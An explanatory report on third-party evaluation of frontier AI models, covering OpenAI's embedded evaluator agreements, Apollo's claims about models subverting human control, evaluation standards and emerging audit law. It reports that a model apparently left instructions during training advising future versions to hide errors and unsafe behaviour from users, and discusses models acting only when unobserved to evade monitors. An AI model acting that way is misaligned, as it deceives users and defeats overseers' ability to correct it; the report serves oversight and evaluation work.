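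Anthropic's interests don't clearly favour a high or a low estimate. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress, but admitting that it had crossed a threshold could bring costly obligations. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress and on where Anthropic stood against its policy. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz wants legislators to use a subpoena to obtain METR's full report. A few officials could then read it in confidence and give a second opinion without giving rivals the roadmap McCandlish fears.

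### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Each of these investigations aimed to answer a question within a fixed period. An embedded evaluator would ideally stay longer and see more of the company's daily work. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under September's White House accord.

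| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training |
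| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 100 weeks of work, nearly four times as much as METR put into its Anthropic study. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

METR has the most freedom within its subject. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can sample checkpoints and read records of what the models did in training and what the monitors flagged. This makes it more likely to find failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

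Goodfire's work is the least like an outside assessment. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work. The work could still make models safer, but it may count as first-party under the conformity-assessment definitions.

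### Apollo's four claims

Apollo built its assessment around specific claims that would have to be true for OpenAI to be confident that its models don't subvert human control. Subversion here means that a model undermines its own alignment or the mechanisms that control it, or those of its successors. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations do not bring it out.
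3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If evaluators find no cases in a random sample of n sessions, they can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable cases is below about 3/n. Suppose Apollo samples 10,000 internal sessions and finds no sign of subversion. The true rate is probably below 0.03% if monitoring catches every attempt, but the limit rises to 0.3% if it catches only one in ten. If models can choose to act only when they expect to go unnoticed, finding no cases gives hardly any reassurance.

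The first claim is about causes, so it adds a different kind of evidence. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Apollo will be able to examine training data, rewards, the models' reasoning and records of what staff changed, and to query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes a worrying case that OpenAI has already published, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

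The design will let readers see which claim each piece of evidence supports and which claims Apollo couldn't test. But the agreement limits access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, so a favourable result would not cover OpenAI's other models. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats as essential the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

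### Veto, redaction and interviews

The terms of publication differ even between projects at the same company:

| Project | What the company controls | What the evaluator may disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report | Its own non-public information, and whether to stay in the project | Redactions highly relevant to the conclusions |
| METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post | Approval of the whole post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
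| METR's Anthropic study | All non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depend on them |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for the findings | How redactions affect the conclusions |

A company with the right to approve a whole report can block its conclusions. Letting the company redact only the evidence is much better for readers, but it can still leave them with a conclusion they can't check, as the Anthropic study shows. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. They could still disagree over information that is both confidential and embarrassing, and OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for resolving disputes.

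OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure periods, which can give a company time to fix a weakness before the public learns of it. METR published its July and August 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October.

The rules on interviews are unusually strict. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must bring in OpenAI first. Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

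There is some reason for the attestation rule, since an engineer may misremember a detail and a careless remark could be published as the company's position. An evaluator can also use an interview as a lead and look for the same fact in the data. The approval list is harder to defend, because a worried employee who isn't on it can't speak to Apollo without the employer's knowledge. Anthropic's interviews with METR were also limited, but by subject.

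### Altman's pledge

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to let in embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, saying independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the agreements were very narrow in scope, that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

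OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

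Both accounts can be accurate. The agreements let outsiders examine parts of training that the pre-release testers described earlier could only ask about, and OpenAI offered this voluntarily. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme for that reason but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge. He is right on the published terms. An employee can usually talk to a colleague without approval, and doesn't have to know in advance which claim a conversation will bear on. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still meet the pledge later.

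Anthropic has promised outsiders access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and talking to staff, and has named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It has acknowledged that the standards for access and reporting are unsettled. Anthropic treats the METR study as separate from this programme, but its redactions in that study show that wide access for evaluators doesn't guarantee much evidence for the public.

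The missing Slack access may matter because evaluators who work from a list of documents can ask only for records they have reason to think exist. With access to ordinary messages between colleagues, they might find a failed test or an ignored warning that nobody had written up.

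## How an evaluator's method becomes a de facto standard

OpenAI defended its November agreements partly by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Elsewhere in the field, standards have emerged without a standards body. One group publishes a method, others adopt it because they want comparable results, and eventually anyone who uses a different method has to explain why.

### How conventions take hold

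The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of this process in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which explains why typewriters kept a keyboard layout from the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because most machines had it, offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, and retraining cost too much for any one office to change. This is path dependence, in which early and partly accidental events still determine an outcome long after the reasons for them have gone. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a much better rival layout was weak. We therefore can't tell from a method's survival alone whether it is the best one available or a bad one that people are stuck with.

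*The Economics of Compatibility Standards* (David and Greenstein, 1990) distinguishes sponsored de facto standards, which have an owner who promotes them, from unsponsored ones, which spread without an owner. Most evaluators' methods fall in between. METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintain and promote theirs but don't charge for them.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private bodies whose rules acquire public force. One of their main cases is the board that writes international accounting standards, which the EU requires listed companies to use. They found that those who get involved early with good information gain influence, while latecomers bear most of the cost of adapting. An AI evaluator can gain authority in a similar way when a government report or a company's safety policy cites its results.

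An inferior measure can stay in use because organisations benefit from being able to compare results. Suppose, as an invented example, that 21 organisations use an old measure. Each gets 5 points from the measure itself and half a point for every other organisation whose results it can compare with its own, for a total of 15. A new measure gives 8 points plus the same half-points, but switching loses 2 points. If everyone switched, each would have 16. An organisation that switched alone would have only 6, so nobody switches first. Switching leaves an organisation better off only once ten others have switched.

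Unlike typists changing keyboard layouts, evaluators can run the old and new measures side by side for a while. This takes computing and staff time, but it preserves the old comparisons.

### Four tests of standard status

Popularity alone doesn't make a method a standard. Four kinds of evidence would show that one has become a standard in practice:

- Rivals report it, including those who would look better on another measure.
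- Outsiders can reproduce it without the help of the group that invented it.
- Decisions depend on it, so that a different result would have led to a different action.
- People who depart from it explain why.

Here is how four methods do:

| Method | Rivals report it | Outsiders can reproduce it | Decisions depend on it | Departures get an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's time horizon | Yes | The analysis, but not the measurements | Little evidence | Sometimes |
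| AISI's Inspect software | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly | Rarely |
| Scaling policies | Yes | The format, but not the judgements | Yes | Often |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | No | No | Yes | Too early to say |

### The time horizon

METR published its chart when people who followed AI progress badly wanted one. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, published by Second Thoughts in 2025, explained that tests had been saturated and replaced too quickly to show a long-term trend. METR's chart solved this by using a scale of human working time, and it came early enough that later researchers had to relate their work to it.

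Other evaluators now treat METR's time horizon as a reference. Epoch AI cited the speed-up in METR's series as consistent with the one in its own index, and AISI applied the method to cyber tasks. OpenAI sorts its internal research tasks by how long they would take a person. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says he would choose the time horizon if he could look at only one benchmark. The blogger foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, gives busy policymakers the same advice. He also calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the evidence. Being cited there gives the measure some official standing, although no government has adopted it.

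METR's chart spread more widely than its caveats. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes how it spread through social media and reached the Financial Times within weeks. He praises the technical report for its careful warnings but says that METR's blog and tweets left them out. The simplest version of a method is the easiest to copy, which helps explain why most people quote the 50% horizon without its interval or version number.

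Others can only partly reproduce METR's time horizon measure. METR publishes the data behind both versions of the series, so critics such as Nguyen and Fithian could refit the curve. But because most of the tasks are unpublished, only METR can produce an official time horizon for a new model.

Forecasters now use the series as an input. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and took this to suggest a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown was not yet visible.

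There is much less evidence that anyone bases decisions on the time horizon. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a checkpoint at software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but it came five months before METR's chart and didn't require METR's suite. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR did use its own 20-hour limit to support a conclusion about risk, though the conclusion was METR's, not OpenAI's. Financial markets may be more sensitive. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* says they move on small changes in AI assessments. The article also quotes METR's Joel Becker as "increasingly nervous" about the group's measurements. His unease is reasonable if investors act on a single estimate when its upper limit is several times as high.

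### Inspect

AISI's Inspect is the field's clearest case of shared infrastructure. Epoch AI runs its benchmarks on it, and METR calls it widely adopted. METR has also switched to Inspect itself, which is better evidence of adoption than its description because METR is a partner of AISI. METR built Hawk, an open-source platform for running agent evaluations at scale, on top of Inspect, and lists it in its *Featured Research*. Anyone who adopts Hawk also adopts Inspect, and would have to replace both to switch later.

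Inspect prevailed even though METR had built its own program, Vivaria, in 2023, before AISI released Inspect to the public in May 2024. Inspect had a government institute to maintain it and a growing number of other users, whose tasks and repairs everyone could share.

METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect shows how hard it can be to switch programs. At METR's usual six attempts per task, running 14 models on the new suite of 228 tasks takes about 19,000 runs. On the old tasks, METR measured a time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, although the confidence intervals overlapped widely. METR had to test two other models in Vivaria because their developers were about to withdraw them. An evaluator with fewer staff might reasonably have kept its old program.

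Inspect standardises how evaluators write down and run a test, which makes another group's test easier to repeat and differences in its settings easier to find. Using Inspect doesn't make results comparable, since evaluators can still choose different prompts, tools and token limits. Company decisions depend on results that evaluators get with Inspect, but hardly ever on the choice of Inspect itself.

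An article from the think tank CEPA says that governments, industry and researchers depend on AISI's evaluations. It also says that AISI publishes its methods and findings on Inspect instead of keeping them proprietary, but this overstates AISI's openness, because the institute keeps many of its most sensitive tasks secret. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA he doubts that any single third-party evaluator could set global standards.

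### Scaling policies

The third method is a type of document called a responsible scaling policy. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, proposed in September 2023 that developers adopt these policies. Each one states how capable a model the company can handle with its present safeguards, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until the safeguards improve. Anthropic published its first that month. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Also that May, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies.

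METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later described components that recur across twelve published policies, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards at deployment. Competing companies had adopted the same basic structure within a few years. Another company could now use METR's comparison as a template, and a policy without thresholds would look incomplete.

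METR has also helped companies write their policies, so the common elements partly reflect its own advice. Their recurrence therefore doesn't show that twelve companies independently found them to be right. A list of what the policies share also leaves out any danger that none of them addresses.

These policies affect decisions because crossing a threshold is supposed to bring stronger safeguards, but the company usually judges for itself whether it has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that outsiders can now take part in that judgment. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. They could disagree this precisely only because Anthropic had written the threshold down. A similar disagreement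 between companies would have been harder to resolve, since each words its thresholds differently.

### How Epoch AI's index became Anthropic's

Epoch AI published the Epoch Capabilities Index, a method that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic copied the code, added its own tests and used the resulting index, known as AECI, in a safety decision. METR then used AECI as evidence about Anthropic.

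Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic began using it in its Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations with Claude Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an independent summary of the model's system card. Anthropic (2026) published the card on 7 April and revised it the next day, partly to rename its version so that readers would not confuse it with the public leaderboard. The correction mattered because a company that adopts a well-known measure also takes on some of its reputation.

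Anthropic used the index to look for a bend in its rate of progress. The slope ratio divides the rate after a chosen date, the breakpoint, by the rate before it. In another summary of the card, hugobowne reports ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Invented figures show why the choice matters so much:

| Month | 0 | 12 | 18 | 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index | 100 | 110 | 116 | 124 |

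With a breakpoint at month 12, the index rises by 0.83 points a month before it and 1.4 after, a ratio of about 1.7. With a breakpoint at month 18, the rates are 0.89 and 2, a ratio of 2.25. The later breakpoint leaves only four months of data after it, so one strong model can dominate the result.

Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, though it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. The threshold decision depended on what had caused progress to speed up, and the index could show only that it had.

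Later system cards continued the series. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7, as Infobae reports, and METR got 1.9 by adding unreleased models. The two figures are close partly because they share most of their data. METR checked and updated Anthropic's analysis but did not measure the ratio independently.

Similar confusion arose over Mythos Preview. Todd had written that outsiders thought the model was on trend on Epoch AI's index, but that on Anthropic's version it seemed to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied to Todd that both interpretations came from the same set of Anthropic scores, not from two separate indices.

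The index still makes models much easier to compare. Anthropic can place an unreleased model on the same scale as hundreds of others, and METR could use older public models to estimate the earlier rate of progress. METR could also include other developers' models, which it could not have done with a wholly private index. Including them lowered its estimate to 1.4 and showed how much the estimate depends on Anthropic's own series.

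Anthropic's internal benchmarks are less independent because Anthropic chooses them, runs them, and can use them to guide training. METR could check some of this because, according to Mowshowitz, it saw sample tasks, model answers and what agents spent on the tasks. Readers can't check it, and Epoch AI can't either unless Anthropic shares the tests.

Comparing a ratio of two rates is safer than comparing scores, because the ratio stays the same if the index's zero or unit changes. But few results link Anthropic's internal tests to the public ones. If older models' positions depend mostly on public tests and newer models' on internal ones, an error in that link could stretch one part of the scale and not the other. The measured acceleration would then partly reflect the change of tests. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, and that mathematics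 drives more of the recent movement in Epoch AI's index. Even if the link were perfect, the two indices would still measure somewhat different mixtures of skills.

The index may overstate progress because it focuses on checkable tasks, but METR adds that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The two errors might cancel out, though nobody has measured either well enough to know.

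Of the four methods, AECI has the closest documented link to a company's decision about a dangerous capability, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. The time horizon is much easier to examine but has much less influence on such decisions. Companies have some reason to prefer measures they control, since an internal index can include their latest models and most sensitive tests. But outsiders need to see more of such an index when a safety decision depends more heavily on it.

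### Measures that lost their place, or never had one

De facto standards can lose their status quickly. SWE-bench Verified lost much of its standing once OpenAI stopped supporting it. According to hugobowne, in *Section 6*, Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, out of the Mythos Preview card because it could not rule out contamination. That is one company's decision about one model, but the omission needed an explanation, which suggests that readers expected a score. Vivaria also lost its place when its own maker replaced it.

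Other measures become famous without becoming rules that developers follow. Chatbot Arena clearly influenced companies, as the Llama 4 episode showed, but no major developer is known to have used an Arena rating as a threshold for safeguards. Similarly, OpenAI featured ARC-AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, but a high score doesn't oblige a developer to do anything.

A finding can also change a product without any standard measure. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. AISI's findings gave OpenAI specific, serious faults to repair, which the model's position on a chart would not have done.

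### What convergence costs

A common method saves new evaluators from designing everything themselves, and it makes errors easier to find because more people use the same tools. It also lets a reader compare a company's claims over several years. UK AISI lists comparability as one purpose of the international network's best-practice guidance.

Lock-in has been a moderate problem so far. METR changed its software, corrected its statistics and introduced a new generation of tasks within a year, and users mostly adopted the changes. But there is still pressure for continuity. Version 1.1 kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, which make up about two-thirds of the new suite. Headlines also still used the 50% horizon after the suite had become too easy to measure it well for the best models.

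Shared blind spots are the more serious danger. The time horizon, AISI's cyber series, Epoch AI's index and AECI all rely mostly on tasks that a program can score. Their agreement is good evidence of rapid progress on such tasks, but it adds little evidence about work that needs judgement. METR has compared trends on nine benchmarks, including robotics and self-driving, and found broadly similar rates of progress. That reduces the worry that the trend is peculiar to software, but most benchmarks need answers that are easy to check.

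Policies can share a gap in the same way. METR thought the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked a large speed-up before full automation. If other companies had copied that reasoning, their agreement would have made the omission harder to notice.

### Training towards the test

Once a score matters to customers, investors or regulators, developers have reason to train for it. They can do this without cheating, by building many practice tasks that resemble the test. A model may then improve much more at the test than at the work the test represents.

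The evidence of this is fairly good for public measures. Meta's conversational variant of Llama 4 is the clearest case. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker results on unpublished tests and Epoch AI's evidence about open-weight models also support this, but less conclusively.

Anthropic's contamination checks are evidence against the simplest form of the suspicion. Anthropic filtered out SWE-bench problems that Mythos Preview might have memorised, and the model's advantage persisted however strict the filter was. But Anthropic ran the check itself, and because the check looks for recall of particular answers, it would not detect practice on thousands of similar problems.

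No public evidence shows that a developer has trained on METR's hidden tasks, but the tasks are not perfectly secret. A company whose servers run the model receives them during testing, and OpenAI had not promised to delete what METR sent during the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment. Developers can also see from the published examples what kind of task to imitate.

Hidden tasks are the most direct defence against training towards a public test, especially when an evaluator compares results on the two. If a new model gained 25 points over its predecessor on a public test but only 10 on a hidden test where gains used to be similar, the 15-point difference would suggest training towards the public test. The comparison works only if the two tests remain similar in content and difficulty.

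Using several evaluators helps if they set different kinds of tasks. A developer can tailor its training to one suite more easily than to METR's software projects, SecureBio's refusal tests and ARC Prize's games at once. Five evaluators running the same public benchmark in Inspect would catch mistakes in each other's settings, but a developer could still raise its scores with all five by training for that benchmark.

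The remaining defence is to retire tests under a rule announced in advance. For example, an evaluator could commit to replacing a suite when the best model passes 80% of it, and run several models on both versions so that scores on the two can be compared. METR did part of this when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, but the replacement tasks arrived only six months later. A fixed rule would also make it harder to keep a flattering test or drop an embarrassing one.

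To choose a replacement, evaluators could follow the advice of France's evaluation institute, INESIA, which recommends that those with limited resources first identify who will use a result, for what decision, and which results would change the next step. By that rule, a test that no longer informs any decision should be among the first they drop, even if everyone still reports it.

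## From shared practice to written standards and law

Shared practice becomes an obligation in three main ways: evaluators write it down as guidance, a standards body adopts a version of it, or a legislature passes a law that refers to good practice or requires companies to use an outside assessor. These routes often overlap. For example, a bill before the US Congress would have auditors use "generally accepted" methods, which in a field this young mostly means the methods that evaluators and government institutes have already written down.

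### Guidance from evaluators and institutes

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers the conditions under which an outsider assesses a model, such as access and control over the findings. SecureBio, a member that helped write it, lists its main requirements under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, autonomy in analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

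SecureBio, for example, asks developers for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which configuration it had for each test and tells readers when its access was too limited to judge something. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. METR's terms for writing about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 fell short of this standard, because OpenAI had to approve the whole post.

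SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1. It never shows some of its tasks to any outside body, and it compares models' results on those tasks with their results on the rest. It marks its tests with canary strings, unique pieces of text that make a leaked task easy to find.

Government institutes have written more about how to run the tests. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026) for third-party evaluators who run automated tests that somebody else built. It doesn't cover safeguard testing, trials with people, tests of how models tend to behave, or agents, although the Network thinks many of the same practices apply to agents. Much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities in 2026 comes from the kinds of test it excludes.

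The guidance is most specific about elicitation. Evaluators should split a benchmark into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. They should record every change, the reason for it and its effect.

These proportions make the score imprecise on a small test. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 3 for experiments and 75 for tuning, which leaves 22 for the score. If the model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 if all 100 questions counted. METR does the opposite and tunes on a small set so that it can score on a larger one. The Network says in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more. METR's choice therefore doesn't really conflict with the advice, though it would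 conflict with a law that copied the percentages without the footnote.

The Network built on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026, because consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary. It also includes the Princeton researchers' own findings on how reliably agents perform, which an average score can hide.

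The three documents ask for different things on the harness and on elicitation:

| Guidance | Harness | Elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Disclose the frameworks, agent scaffolds, tools and settings | Disclose the model configurations and the time available, and any effect on the judgement of risk |
| The Network's guidance | Record the code version and all protocol settings, and look elsewhere for advice on agent scaffolds | Tune on separate items and log each change with its effect |
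| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Covers scaffold design and the isolated environments in which agents run | Covers it under the name "performance optimisation" |

AEF-1 mainly covers what readers learn after an evaluation, while the Network's guidance covers how the evaluator conducts it. Either would have helped readers of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, because when a score always appears with its harness, readers are less likely to compare it with the wrong score. Neither would have settled which harness to use. The Network wants scoring rules to stay the same for every model but lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to measure the most a model can do.

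Voluntary guidance helps only if people follow it. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests of AI models, lists what readers need to know about each test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks companies' reports against it. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best in Gemini 2.5 Pro's met 5 of 19. These models came out before STREAM, so the figures show how companies reported without it. Repeating the count on 2026 reports would show whether the standard had made a difference.

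### Through the standards bodies

NIST is also trying to move testing practice into the formal standards system. It is preparing a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, written with public comments before the official procedure begins. NIST will then give the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the text and the subcommittee takes it up, countries will try to reach consensus on it through the usual process. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document after that or to have more say over it than anyone else.

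The engineering association IEEE has got further with a broader standard, P8000.1, whose working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. It sets out how to score an AI system on principles such as robustness, safety, transparency and fairness. Those scores could help a company buying a recruitment tool, but a government is unlikely to learn from them whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack.

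A formal standard can also be widely adopted and do no good. NIST has outlined a way to judge whether an AI standard meets its goals, such as promoting innovation and minimising harm. A testing standard can be checked more directly, by seeing whether two laboratories that follow it get closer results on the same model than two that don't. Nobody appears to have tried this with the new guidance, although institutes that already test the same models could do so cheaply.

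### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, suggests standardising how much confidence an audit deserves, whatever methods the auditor uses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the paper as the founding framework of AVERI, an auditing institute. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026.

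The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. Each higher level is more demanding, up to AAL-4, which is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The access levels AL1 to AL3 grade only what an evaluator can see and do.

Brundage and colleagues place present practice near the bottom of their scale. They think even the best third-party assessments lack features that auditors in older industries take for granted. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR had to assume that five statements from OpenAI were true. An auditor aiming for AAL-4 would have to check each of them without relying on OpenAI's word.

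A regulator could use the scale to require a minimum level of assurance without choosing a benchmark, and raise the minimum as auditors improve. But the level describes the audit, not the model, so a thorough AAL-3 audit might find a model dangerous. Companies might still be tempted to advertise the level as a safety rating.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, but gives few details about the tests. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies those details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it has more force than ordinary guidance because signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show compliance in another way.

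Companies that sign agree to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, alongside their own tests. These evaluators must have relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The evaluators should get adequate access, information, resources and time (as a guide, at least 20 working days for most evaluations). The technical annex also requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result isn't an artefact of the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

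A company is exempt from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exemptions are reasonable in principle. A small update to an assessed model may not need another month of testing, and no company can hire evaluators who don't exist. But the company is the first to judge whether its model is similar enough to the assessed one, and several small changes can add up to a large one. The other exemption gets easier to use when evaluators are scarce, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the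 pool of qualified people as small. A company that offers poor terms might find nobody willing to do the work and then qualify for the exemption.

Evaluators, whose practice the Code drew on, have already begun to interpret its vague terms. Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels partly to help define what the Code means by appropriate access. METR (2025) has published an example of the safety framework that the Code asks companies to write, with sections on "similarly safe or safer models" and on independent external assessors.

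The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. The Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, draft rules from the spring define these means and tools to include model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a company gives its own employees. The institute thinks this would spare the Commission long legal battles over its powers. If the final text keeps the definition, EU officials could legally demand roughly the access that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily promised embedded evaluators.

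### American states

American legislators mostly use the term independent verification organisation, or IVO, for a licensed body that checks AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues compiled the state measures as of October 2026:

| Measure | Status | Provision on outside assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need an independent audit every year from 2028 |
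| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | The state designates IVOs, but no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot of up to five IVOs; verified companies can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful |
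| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | A voluntary licence, which the state could revoke if an IVO's methods become obsolete |

Illinois law requires developers to have an audit of catastrophic risks by a "competent" and "financially independent" auditor, but names no authority to decide who qualifies. Under California law, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate organisations that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but developers don't have to use them. An Illinois company might sensibly hire an auditor designated by California to show that the auditor is competent, though neither law links the designation to the audit requirement.

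The Illinois law will require large developers in the state to have an audit from 2028. So far, developers have decided for themselves whether to use outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use them "where appropriate", to confirm claims or add expertise.

An annual audit can go out of date quickly because leading companies release several models a year. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the assessor examined, and that a new version needs a fresh review. Findings about how a company tests and supervises all its models will last longer than scores for one model.

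Connecticut relies on an incentive: verification helps companies in a lawsuit. This also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient verifier, so much depends on how carefully the state picks its five verifiers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. A broader discussion draft in June had drawn objections from industry. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one critic of the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

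The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of outside check on developers of frontier models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) summarises these models as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
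| Frequency | Every year | Every six months |
| Question | Does the company follow its own published framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Assessor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | A licensed IVO |

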